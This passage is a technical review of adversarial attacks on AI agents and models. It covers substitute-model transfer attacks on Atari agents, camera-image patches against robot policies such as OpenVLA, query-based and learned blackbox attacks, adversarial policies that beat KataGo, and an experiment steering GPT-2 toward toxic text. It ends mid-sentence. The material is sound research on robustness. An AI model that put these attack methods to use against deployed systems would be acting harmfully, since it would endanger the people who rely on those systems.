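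A third reason is that the substitute becomes less accurate once the attack begins to work. It was trained on recordings of a competent agent, and the attack pushes that agent into positions missing from those recordings. The substitute's gradients may be poor there, which would make the perturbations closer to noise. Zhao and colleagues saw their attacks lose effectiveness as a game went on, and they suggest this explanation.

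The results varied widely between runs because the effect depended heavily on the agent's situation when the attack began. With 20 runs per setting, a modest advantage over noise would have been hard to detect.

The linear example predicts a large advantage over noise, but it applies to much smaller perturbations. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail. That is about 0.0095 per pixel if spread evenly over the 7,056 pixels of the newest frame. In the linear example, noise of this size would typically shift the margin by only 0.008, far too little to change a move. Real agents fail anyway, probably because they have never seen noisy frames, as Inkawhich and colleagues suggest.

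At smaller budgets, the gradient matters. In the whitebox results described earlier, PA-AD made a Pong agent lose every point with an ε of 0.0002, while random noise of the same size had no effect. Zhao and colleagues' criticism that earlier attacks only marginally beat noise is therefore too broad. They are still right to ask for a noise comparison, particularly for attacks through a substitute, which often need larger budgets.

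The researchers also proposed using the ten-step predictions in a "time-bomb" attack, in which the attacker alters a single frame to change an action several steps later. They computed the perturbations on a substitute for a DQN agent and used them on A2C and Rainbow agents. The attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With ε above 0.7, it changed the intended later action more than 70% of the time for every agent and game.

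A perturbation of that size is easy to see, since the full range from black to white is 1. A changed action several steps later is also weak evidence of precise control. If the altered frame changes one move, that move can change later actions without any further planning by the attacker.

### Retained damage in Breakout

One way to measure how well an attack transfers is to divide the damage it does through a substitute by the damage it does with full access. This fraction is the retained damage:

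retained damage = (return without attack − return under the blackbox attack) / (return without attack − return under the whitebox attack)

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* compares several attacks in whitebox and blackbox settings. The blackbox attacker trains a substitute agent in the undisturbed game. The next table shows results for a DQN agent that scores 356 in Breakout without an attack. AAT is the paper's own method, and the timed attack is the one by Lin and colleagues that alters only selected frames.

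| Attack | Return, whitebox | Return, through a substitute | Retained damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 74% |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 83% |
| Timed attack | 58 | 68 | 96% |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 94% |

FGSM does about a quarter less damage when the attacker has to use a substitute agent, while AAT does only 6% less. The paper attributes FGSM's decline to perturbations that fit the substitute too closely. AAT instead learns from 40,000 recorded games in which a mixture of attacks, including random perturbations, disturbs the substitutes.

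An attack can have high retained damage without being strong. The timed attack has slightly higher retained damage than AAT, but it leaves the agent with 68 points, compared with 28 under AAT. Its retained damage is high partly because its whitebox version was comparatively weak.

These percentages don't isolate how much knowing the architecture helps the attacker. All the Atari targets use the same small network, with two convolutional layers and 256 units. The appendix describes substitutes with different architectures, trained with other algorithms (A2C, ACER and ACKTR), but doesn't specify which one was used for Breakout. The blackbox attacker therefore lacks the target's parameters, training algorithm and architecture, and the 26% that FGSM loses could come from any of these.

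The comparison also has no result for random noise alone, so some of the damage attributed to the substitute may be damage that noise would have caused anyway. Retained damage can be misleading without such a baseline, as the traffic-signal study by Saleh and colleagues shows. Their substitute retained 83% to 92% of the damage, but an attacker who knew nothing and always reported the longest permitted queue did about as much damage as the whitebox attack under the same restriction.

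Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. For Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, the main tables give mostly identical average returns for the whitebox and blackbox attacks, and a later table contradicts them. For example, AAT leaves a DQN agent on Qbert with 51 points in one table and 599 in the other. The results for AAT against DQN agents on Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command match across the tables.

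### The same attack in other games

How much damage FGSM retains depends strongly on the game. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked A3C agents using substitutes with different network architectures. Their results, from 2022, are close to those for the DQN agents in the 2026 paper:

| Game | Target | No attack | FGSM, whitebox | FGSM, through a substitute | Retained damage |
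|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A3C (2022) | 346 | 55 | 142 | 70% |
| Breakout | DQN (2026) | 356 | 34 | 118 | 74% |
| Chopper Command | A3C (2022) | 3,260 | 850 | 2,390 | 36% |
| Chopper Command | DQN (2026) | 3,556 | 401 | 2,015 | 49% |
| Pong | A3C (2022) | 20.6 | −20.7 | 20.6 | 0% |
| Pong | DQN (2026) | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 | 4% |

The difference may come partly from how the games are scored. Breakout ends after five missed balls, so an agent that starts missing 2% of balls instead of 1% plays for about half as long and loses roughly half its score. In Pong, if the opponent misses 20% of balls, an agent that misses 1% concedes about one point for every 20 it scores, and one that misses 2% concedes about two. Doubling the agent's miss rate therefore lowers its return only from about 20 to 19. The same increase in miss rate would give a high retained damage in Breakout and almost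 none in Pong.

The perturbation budget also matters. Yu and Sun used an ε of 0.001 for the Pong result in the table, and tripling it lowered the return only to 19.5. Inkawhich and colleagues, whose substitutes succeeded in Pong, illustrate their attack with a perturbation of 0.03.

It is less clear whether taking several gradient steps helps a perturbation transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues found that a multi-step attack did no better than a single step, perhaps because the extra steps overfitted the perturbation to the substitute. Yu and Sun found the opposite in Breakout, where PGD through a substitute left the agent with 80 points and FGSM with the same ε left it with 142. But their timed attack, which applies perturbations of the same size to only some of the frames, left it with 62. Attacking fewer frames should not normally do more damage, so averages over ten games may be too noisy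 to rank these methods. Yu and Sun also report a Pong result of −22, although the lowest possible score is −21.

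## What a wrong guess about the architecture costs

Most of the transfer experiments described so far change several things at once. To measure how much a wrong guess about the architecture weakens an attack, researchers need to withhold the parameters from every attacker and vary only the substitute's architecture. They have done this mostly on image classifiers, and more recently on robot policies.

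### Nine substitutes for one digit classifier

Papernot and colleagues trained a target to recognise handwritten digits, using two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units. They built nine substitutes, all starting from the same 150 images. In each of six rounds, the attacker had the target label the images, retrained the substitute on those labels, and used the substitute's gradients to generate more images. The final attack was FGSM with ε = 0.4, a far larger perturbation than the Atari attacks use.

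| Substitute | Perturbed digits the target misread |
|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target | 76% |
| Convolutional, with other layers (five designs) | 61% to 66% |
| No convolutional layers (three designs) | 43% to 54% |

On average, the attacker lost about 12 percentage points by guessing the wrong layout within the right family, and about 27 by guessing the wrong family. Papernot and colleagues call this a limited impact. They add that the other designs levelled off at 72% to 80% as ε grew, which would mean that a larger ε makes up for most of the loss from a wrong guess. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that raising ε above 0.4 brings little improvement.

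Extra queries can also make up for a wrong guess. The researchers attacked a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, which turned out to be a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. After 800 queries, attacks built with a neural-network substitute misled the classifier on 87% of digits, compared with 96% for a logistic-regression substitute. After 6,400 queries, the success rate was 96% or 97% with either substitute.

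The substitute's architecture affects how often its gradient signs agree with the target's. Papernot and colleagues found that the signs agreed more often as training went on, especially on the central pixels, where the digit is. Substitutes that transferred poorly agreed with the target on fewer pixels. In the worked Pong example, less agreement corresponds to a lower q.

The substitutes without convolutional layers were also the least accurate, so they may have learned less from a small set of images. Accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because in a separate test on traffic signs, adversarial examples made with a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those made with two substitutes with 71%.

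### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All of those substitutes were variations on an ordinary 2016 image classifier. The architectural gap between such classifiers and vision transformers is much larger. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) examined how adversarial examples transfer across that gap and found no earlier large-scale study of the question.

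Other work from that year also found the gap but showed that attacks could cross it. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), perturbations transfer well between networks with similar structures, and those computed on transformers transfer better to other networks. The paper attributes this to transformers relying less on fine detail in the image. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved transfer by ignoring the gradients of the attention units and altering only some parts of the image at each step, which kept the perturbation from fitting the substitute too closely.

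Newer attacks have narrowed the gap. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) computes perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by searching the internal space of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly. It misled the transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier method, and its success rate averaged 86.5% over four transformer targets. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) computed its perturbations on a transformer and averaged 93.6% success across convolutional and transformer targets, changing each pixel by at most 16 grey levels out of 255.

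The direction of the mistake still matters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested a range of attacks, and all of them transferred much worse from the convolutional network Inception-v3 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than in the other direction. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured success rates of 91% to 93% between every pair of vision transformers, but uneven rates between convolutional networks. An attacker who can't decide between the two families therefore has some reason to choose a transformer, at least if a pretrained one is available.

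But two networks in the same family can differ in vulnerability as much as two from different families. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested adversarial patches designed for convolutional networks on several transformers. Success rates ranged from 40% to 99.97%, and the models at both extremes are base-size transformers that divide the image into 16-pixel squares. Differences in training probably explain most of that range. The paper doesn't compare these patches with random ones, so some of the success may come from covering part of the image.

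### A patch made on the wrong base model

Pang and colleagues compared three public base models as substitutes for the robot policy OpenVLA. The attacker computes a square patch on one of these models, and the patch then covers 5% of the robot's camera image at a random position. The tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 attempts in each of four task groups.

A small network called a projector turns the output of OpenVLA's image encoders into 256 tokens for the language model. The attacker adjusts the patch to push these tokens as far as possible from their normal values, including the tokens for areas the patch doesn't cover. The strongest version of the attack also targets a middle layer of the language model, where it weakens the evidence for the objects, attributes and positions that matter to the instruction.

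| Patch | Trained components in common with OpenVLA | Task success | Drop beyond a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.8% | |
| Random noise | | 49.0% | |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA's direct ancestor | 33.2% | 15.8 points |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5-7B | same base language model | 43.8% | 5.2 points |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | no language model, a related image encoder | 48.7% | 0.25 points |

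Random noise would have done more than half the damage that the best patch did. The rest depends heavily on the image encoder. Prismatic and LLaVA both use OpenVLA's language model, Llama-2, but only Prismatic also uses its pair of image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. LLaVA uses CLIP instead, and its patch improves on noise by only a third as much as Prismatic's, so sharing the language model is not enough. PaliGemma has a SigLIP-based encoder without DINOv2, and its patch does no better than noise. Pang and colleagues didn't test a substitute with the same encoders as OpenVLA and a different language model, so it remains unclear whether the encoders would be enough on their own.

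All three substitutes are built on transformers, so an attacker who correctly guessed only that the target was a transformer could have gained 16 points or none, depending on which substitute they downloaded.

OpenVLA's training started from Prismatic's parameters, so Prismatic gives the attacker more than the right layout. The comparison doesn't include a network with the same layout but independently trained parameters. The 15.8 points therefore measure the value of knowing which model OpenVLA was trained from, and knowing the layout alone is probably worth less.

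Knowing the robot's tasks made almost no difference by comparison. A patch computed from real-world robot images in the BridgeData V2 dataset left OpenVLA with a 32.9% success rate, about the same as a patch computed from images of the LIBERO tasks themselves. Patches made on Prismatic also worked on UniVLA, which descends from the same model as OpenVLA. They cut its success rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, while random noise left it at 67.6%.

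### When the right ancestor hardly helps

Even a patch made on the correct ancestor, PaliGemma, had little effect on π0.5. The policy completes 96.6% of the tasks without an attack, 94.6% with a random patch and 93.6% with the PaliGemma patch.

Pang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the extensive retraining left the policy representing images differently from the public copy of PaliGemma. Second, π0.5 refines each movement over many steps, which they think smooths out the disturbance before it reaches the arm.

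They didn't test the two reasons separately, and another of their results suggests that the choice of attack also matters. A patch computed with full access to OpenVLA and designed to distort its actions cut π0.5's success rate to 87.7% or 82.9%, depending on the images used. OpenVLA has a different ancestor from π0.5, yet this patch did more damage than any patch made on PaliGemma.

If the first reason is correct, it suggests that knowing only the target's layout helps an attacker little. PaliGemma has the same layout as most of π0.5, but its parameters no longer match π0.5's, and the attacker gains about one point from using it.

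### Patches that transfer between robot policies

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer across architectures. The attacker has full access to one trained robot policy and uses it to attack others. The idea is that a camera-guided robot must find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. The attack suppresses the features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble an arm's, so the policy plans from the wrong starting point.

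The researchers made a patch using one version of OpenVLA and tested it on eleven other policies. The table shows the average failure rate for each group, and the earlier attack is the strongest of those they compared.

| Targets | Random noise | Earlier attack on the action output | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 34% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 7% | 18% | 74% |
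| Four versions of CronusVLA | 10% | 13% | 21% |

The earlier attack, which tries to distort OpenVLA's actions, mostly fails on UniVLA, which represents actions differently. VLA-Hijack avoids that problem by working on image features. But OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from Prismatic, so this success doesn't contradict what Pang and colleagues found about using the wrong ancestor. Transfer to CronusVLA, which uses several frames and outputs continuous actions, was much weaker, with failure rates of 12% to 28%.

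Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, found a similar pattern. They made a patch on OpenVLA and tried it on OpenVLA-OFT, which differs mainly in its output. In simulation, the patch cut the success rate of a version trained on all the tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. Versions trained separately on each group of tasks did better, with success rates that averaged 43.5% under the patch. The researchers describe π0, which has a different base model, as the most challenging target.

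A wrong guess about the output does little to weaken an attack on the image features if the policies derive from the same earlier model, but it matters much more for an attack on the actions.

### The right method with the wrong parameters

None of these robot experiments separates the effect of the layout from that of the parameters. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it includes attacks between separately trained policies of the same design. It studies behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. All the policies process images with the same small convolutional network, ResNet-18, but differ in how they turn the result into actions. The attacker adds one fixed perturbation, with ε = 0.0625, to every camera frame.

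The next table shows success rates in a task where the arm moves a soda can from one bin to another. It doesn't include the fifth method as a target because that method almost never succeeded, even without an attack. The last column averages results from substitutes trained with each of the other four methods.

| Target | Random noise | Whitebox | Substitute with the same method | Substitutes with other methods |
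|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 72% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| LSTM | 83% | 5% | 48% | 42% |
| Diffusion policy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Transformer | 93% | 1% | 30% | 77% |

Averaged over the four targets, a substitute trained with the target's method lowered success by 67 points more than random noise did. A substitute trained with a different method lowered it by 35 points more than noise, so knowing the method roughly doubled the attacker's gain. Matching the method didn't always help, though, since the best substitute for the LSTM was a diffusion policy, which cut success to 11%.

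In an easier task, lifting a cube, knowing the method helped an attacker little without the parameters. A whitebox attack reduced the plain network's success from 97% to 7%, but an attack built on a separately trained copy of the same design reduced it only to 77%. Against the diffusion policy and the transformer, attacks built on copies did almost no damage. These methods differ in their training objective as well as their layers, so the experiment doesn't show that architecture alone caused the difference.

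### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Most of these robot policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. The attacks depend on how a network turns an image into an action, and that calculation is the same for either kind of training. The results should therefore carry over best to reinforcement learning agents built on a public image encoder or vision-language model. Lu and colleagues mention VLAs refined with reinforcement learning. A patch made on the ancestor model may well work on those too, unless the extra training changes the image features as much as it apparently did in π0.5.

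An Atari agent trained from scratch isn't derived from a public model, so its attacker can't gain or lose 15.8 points depending on which model they download. In more relevant experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues, the imitator deliberately had a different architecture from the target's, yet attacks using it worked about as well as attacks using a retrained agent. Training the imitator on the target's behaviour may make up for a wrong architecture, much as extra queries did for Papernot and colleagues.

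The size of the effect may not carry over in either case. A robot either completes its task or fails, while a game agent's return can fall gradually, so the same number of wrong actions can affect the two measures very differently.

### A specific guess or a partly similar substitute

An attacker who suspects that a robot runs on a descendant of Prismatic can make the patch on Prismatic, or choose a model that they know has some parts in common with the target. The results of Pang and colleagues give a rough way to decide. Suppose a right guess gains 15.8 points over a random patch, a wrong guess gains 0.25, and the partly similar model reliably gains 5.2. If the guess is right with probability p, it is the better choice when

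15.8p + 0.25(1 − p) > 5.2

which means p > 4.95/15.55, or about 32%.

In the sample of published robot policies used earlier, 26% were based on OpenVLA, Prismatic or the same combination of parts. At that probability, the specific guess gains 4.3 points on average, less than the partly similar model. If further evidence raised the probability to 41%, the specific guess would gain 6.6 points and become the better choice.

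The threshold varies only from 29% to 34% across the four groups of LIBERO tasks. But the 5.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points if each success rate comes from 2,000 attempts, and changing the gain by one standard error moves the overall threshold to 22% or 41%. The calculation also assumes gains like those against OpenVLA. Against π0.5, a correct guess gained only about one point, so neither choice is likely to be much better than random noise.

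The calculation applies to an attacker who gets one attempt. Someone testing their own robot can make a patch using each plausible base model, try them all and report the worst result.

### Attacking several substitutes at once

Attackers usually hedge against a wrong guess by using an ensemble, looking for one perturbation that works on several substitute networks at once. At each step, they add up the gradients from all the substitutes and follow the sum. Features specific to one network tend to cancel, while those shared by several networks reinforce each other.

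In the worked Pong example, all the slopes have the same size, so adding the substitutes' gradients is equivalent to taking a majority vote on each sign. Suppose five substitutes each get 60% of the signs right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right on about 68% of the inputs, and the shift in the margin rises from 0.056 to 0.103. The larger shift is just enough to change the agent's move, which no single substitute could do at that budget.

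Real substitutes often make the same mistakes, especially if they belong to the same family. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that perturbations made with an ensemble of four convolutional networks misled those four on 99% to 100% of images, but misled a standard vision transformer on only 32% and three other transformer designs on 53% to 68%. A more elaborate way of combining the gradients did no better on the standard transformer. An attacker who might guess the wrong family has to include more than one in the ensemble.

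*ADVEDM* (2025) used an ensemble against models whose architecture the attacker didn't know at all. The attack makes a vision-language model overlook an object in a picture, or see one that isn't there. It succeeded at removing objects 77% of the time with access to the target's own image encoder, and 58% of the time with an ensemble of four public encoders against commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The success rate for adding objects fell by about 30 percentage points. The ensemble attack had twice the perturbation budget, so not knowing the encoder probably reduces success by more than these drops suggest.

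Attackers can also use a substitute network trained to resist perturbations. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made with such networks transfer better within and between the convolutional and transformer families. Lu and colleagues considered this training too computationally demanding for a large robot policy. They imitated its effect by adding a small perturbation that counteracted the patch while they optimised the patch. However, leaving this step out weakened their attack by less than one point.

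Pang and colleagues made each patch on a single base model, so their results don't show how well an ensemble of candidate ancestors would work. If three ancestors were equally likely and the gains matched those measured on OpenVLA, picking one at random would gain 5.4 points on average. A patch made on all three would do better if it kept more than about 34% of the 15.8-point gain, whichever ancestor was correct.

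## Attacks that need no model of the network

An attacker can also do without a substitute model. Someone who can run the target often enough, or play against it, can find its weaknesses by trial and error, and it hardly matters whether the target is convolutional, recurrent or a transformer. These attacks rely on queries to the target, steps in its environment, or both, and the amount of interaction they need ranges from tens of millions of steps to none.

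### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker limited to queries can estimate the network's slopes one at a time by finite differences, which means raising one input slightly, then lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the results. For a loss L, an observation s and a small step h, the slope for input i is approximately

[L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else. Each slope takes two queries, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The Hopper robot's 11 readings take 22 queries. A single 84 × 84 frame takes 14,112, which at 15 decisions a second comes to more than 200,000 queries a second.

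Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this "too slow" for real-time use and try two ways to speed it up. In the first, adaptive sampling, the attacker tests some random pixels, keeps those with steep slopes, tests their neighbours, and repeats. This takes fewer queries if the steep slopes lie close together, as they probably would around the ball in Pong. In the second, the attacker computes one perturbation from the first few frames and adds it to every later frame.

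The table shows their results for a DQN agent in the driving simulator TORCS, with ε = 0.05. The reward is the total over the first 500 frames.

| Attack | Queries per attacked frame | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 571 |
| Random noise | none | 582 |
| FGSM, whitebox | | 6 |
| FGSM through a substitute | none | 45 |
| Finite differences | 14,112 | 12 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,200 | 221 |
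| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43 |
| Finite differences on the first 10 frames, then reused | none after the first 10 frames | 9 |

Finite differences did 99% as much damage as the whitebox attack, and noise did none, so here an attacker who could query the network needed almost no other knowledge of it. Reusing one perturbation worked just as well and took about 141,000 queries in total, but it was less reliable elsewhere. A version that used fewer queries by combining reuse with adaptive sampling did no damage to the HalfCheetah robot at ε = 0.005, while whitebox FGSM cut the robot's return from 8,257 to 3,448.

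Pan and colleagues let their attacker see the action values, since the chosen move would usually be the same for both queries. The attacker also needs a copy of the agent, or an online service that returns its outputs, because a live agent acts on each observation and the game moves on before the attacker can query the same frame again.

Time matters less when the attacker can prepare the perturbation in advance. One experiment used a printed patch placed in front of a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. The patch computed from queries succeeded from 50% of viewing angles, compared with 55% for the whitebox patch.

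### Searching at random

An attacker can also try changes to the input without computing a gradient. SimBA, developed for image classifiers, moves the image in one random direction at a time and keeps the changes that help the attack. Square Attack does the same with randomly placed squares.

In the worked Pong example, with ε = 0.001, changing one input in the right direction reduces the margin by 0.00001, so closing a margin of 0.1 takes 10,000 correct changes. The attacker picks the right direction first time for half of these and needs a second query for the rest, so one frame takes about 15,000 queries. With 400 queries, the attacker would shift the margin by only 0.0027, compared with a typical shift of 0.0017 from random noise.

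A larger perturbation budget makes up for a shortage of queries. At ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels, the same 400 queries would shift the margin by 0.084, almost enough to change the move. *SEBA* tested both methods at that budget on simulated robots that use camera images. On the Walker Walk task, SimBA cut the return from 944 to 69 with 400 queries per step, while Square Attack cut it only to 752 with 202 queries per step.

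### SEBA: making the queries in advance

An attacker who can't make hundreds of queries between two actions can make them beforehand and train a network on the results. SEBA trains a generator, which turns each frame into a perturbation within the budget. During the attack itself, the attacker runs the generator once per step and doesn't query the target at all. Training goes as follows:

1. Record some real play and use it to train a world model, a network that predicts the next frame and the reward from earlier frames and actions.
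2. Let the generator alter the frames that the target receives. Record the target's actions, the rewards and the frames that follow.
3. Train a critic on these records to estimate how much reward the target will still collect while under attack.
4. Freeze the critic and adjust the generator so that the critic's estimate falls. At the same time, train a discriminator to tell altered frames from clean ones, and train the generator to fool it.
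5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds.

The critic learns by comparing its estimate for an altered frame s̃ and action a with the value

y = r + γ Q(s̃′, a′)

where s̃′ is the next altered frame and a′ is the action the target takes on seeing it. This is the DQN formula with the target's actual choice in place of the best available action. The attacker never needs the target's gradients, because the critic is the attacker's own network and its slopes show which changes to a frame go with low future reward.

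The attack is more effective when the critic is trained on altered frames. Training it on clean frames instead raised the agent's return on Walker Walk under attack from 36 to 118. Removing the discriminator made the perturbations easier to see but had little effect on the damage they did.

The world model reduces real interaction by adding four imagined steps to each real one. The attacker needs 160,000 steps in the robot's environment instead of 800,000, and the attack on Walker Walk is equally strong. The attacker still has to query the target 800,000 times, because only the target can supply its action for an imagined frame.

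### Ahead of whitebox attacks on robots, behind in Pong

The next table compares SEBA with other attacks at the same ε. The learned adversary is the 2021 method that trains a network to choose perturbations without using gradients. It and SEBA are the only blackbox attacks in the table.

| Task | No attack | PGD | Maximal action difference | PA-AD | Learned adversary | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
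| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 324 | 631 | 36 |
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 147 | 272 | 2 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 45 | 593 | 0 |
| Pong | 21 | | 15 | −21 | 18 | 3 |
| Freeway | 34 | | 21 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Alien | 8,858 | | 3,364 | 443 | 7,400 | 982 |

SEBA did more damage than any of the whitebox attacks on the three robot tasks because those attacks made poor use of their full knowledge of the network. PGD and maximal action difference choose each perturbation for its immediate effect, while SEBA's critic estimates the reward over the rest of the episode. A whitebox attacker could run SEBA too, so the result doesn't mean that knowing less is an advantage.

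PA-AD also plans ahead, so its return of 324 on Walker Walk is harder to explain. *SEBA* attributes it to the difficulty of learning a policy that must output about 21,000 pixel changes. That explanation fits the learned adversary better than PA-AD, whose director only chooses a direction for the robot's action. It seems more likely that the researchers, who had to adapt PA-AD to images, adapted or trained it poorly.

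The Atari results include a fairer test of how much gradients help, because PA-AD, which uses gradients, and the learned adversary both plan ahead and both had 2 million steps of play and 2 million queries. In Pong, PA-AD left the agent with −21 and the learned adversary left it with 18. SEBA closed 15 points of that 39-point gap without gradients, using only 80,000 steps and 400,000 queries. It came much closer to PA-AD in Alien, where it did 94% as much damage, compared with 43% in Pong.

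SEBA does relatively worse in Atari games than on robots, probably because Atari actions are discrete and robot actions are continuous. A small change to the image slightly changes a robot's action and its reward, so the critic can learn from gradual differences. The Pong agent's move stays the same until a perturbation is strong enough to change it. An attacker who sees only the moves can't tell how close a failed attempt came, whereas PA-AD can calculate this from the network.

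The paper gives no results for random noise, so some of the damage may come from general fragility. This is unlikely on Reacher Hard, because the random squares of Square Attack left the return at 871. Some of the whitebox results also look weak. Maximal action difference left the Pong agent with 15 points, although ten steps of PGD had lowered another Pong agent's score to −21 with an eighth of the budget.

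### An opponent that wins by lying down

All of these attackers must be able to alter the target's observations, whereas an adversarial policy only has to play against the target. Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies in simulated robot games, including one in which a runner must get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

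To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

The runner's network is fully connected, while the targets in the other games are LSTMs. The same attack method worked against both kinds, and the attacker didn't need to know which one it faced.

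The attack depended much more on what the adversary could do in the game. In sumo wrestling, falling over loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This was very effective against one target but won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, fewer than normal opponents won. The adversary did even worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Its joint positions then supplied only 15 of the target's inputs, compared with 24 for humanoids.

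Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying across its path, which suggests that confusing the runner had become harder.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Those targets were far from expert. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found ways to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest public Go program and much better than any human player. The attacker has greybox access. It can run KataGo's network on any board position and knows the published architecture, but it doesn't use the weights.

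KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and each position it examines is called a visit. The adversary also searches, but it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary starts training with random parameters and plays first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions that search more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. A simple rule against passing too early stopped the adversary completely.

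The researchers added that rule to KataGo and trained a second adversary for 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. Until one move before the capture, KataGo often predicts that it will win. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games, although a move at that setting can take over an hour on a good home computer.

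The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It also depends heavily on having practised against its target, and won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Finding the weakness took millions of queries, but one of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and used it to beat several programs without further queries or a computer's help.

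KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the KataGo of December 2023. KataGo's developer added more adversarial positions to the training data in February 2024, but another version of the attack then won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024 at 65,536 visits. By that point, the defences had made the attack less reliable and meant it required more compute, but they had not removed the weakness.

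### What an opponent gains by seeing inside the target

None of these results shows how much better the adversary would do if it knew more. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this directly in a simulated football game. They trained opponents against 20 fixed targets in the same way, changing only what the opponent could see of the target's network:

- nothing, as in a normal adversarial policy
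- the probability of each action and the target's estimate of how well it is doing
- the activity of the last hidden layer
- all of these together

Each opponent trained for 50 million steps. In this game, the two that could see the network's hidden layer were as good after 5 million steps as the blackbox opponent was after 50 million.

More play didn't close the gap either. After 50 million steps of interaction, all three opponents with inside information were still significantly stronger. The opponent that saw only probabilities and the value estimate gained less than the two that saw the hidden layer, so seeing a few outputs is a poor substitute for whitebox access, at least in this game.

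Part of the advantage comes from the opponent receiving the target's action probabilities before choosing its own move, which lets it anticipate what the target is likely to do. This benefit of whitebox access depends on having the target's parameters, so guessing the architecture would not provide it.

In a second experiment, the attackers learned to make the small language model GPT-2 produce toxic text. Attackers that could read the model's internal activity trained faster but had no clear advantage by the end. This comparison understates the value of access to the model's internals, because even the "blackbox" attacker could alter GPT-2's internal activity, though not read it.

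To make agents more robust, Casper and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents while an adversary disturbed their actions, then tested them with altered friction and body mass. Agents trained against a whitebox adversary did no better than those trained against a blackbox one. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a February 2023 workshop paper by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reports a modest gain on Hopper, from an average return of 645 to 716. The evidence for a benefit is weak because the two experiments used different training algorithms and both kept only the best half of the agents.

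### Confusing a team without seeing its actions

The most limited attackers can't query the target, play against it or see what it does. Andam and colleagues show that such an attacker can still disrupt a team of cooperating agents, because the agents must agree on what is happening around them. If two robots have to catch the same moving object, an attacker can make each one see it in a different place.

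The Misalign attack uses only recorded observations. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. Agents that see the same situation have related observations, so the prediction error is normally small. During the attack, the attacker uses ten steps of PGD to find perturbations that maximize this error. The attacker recorded 5,000 steps of observations in most experiments, but 1,000 were often enough.

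The Hadamard attack doesn't read the observations at all. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's input and chooses the patterns so that they push the agents in perpendicular directions. For four agents with four inputs each, the patterns are:

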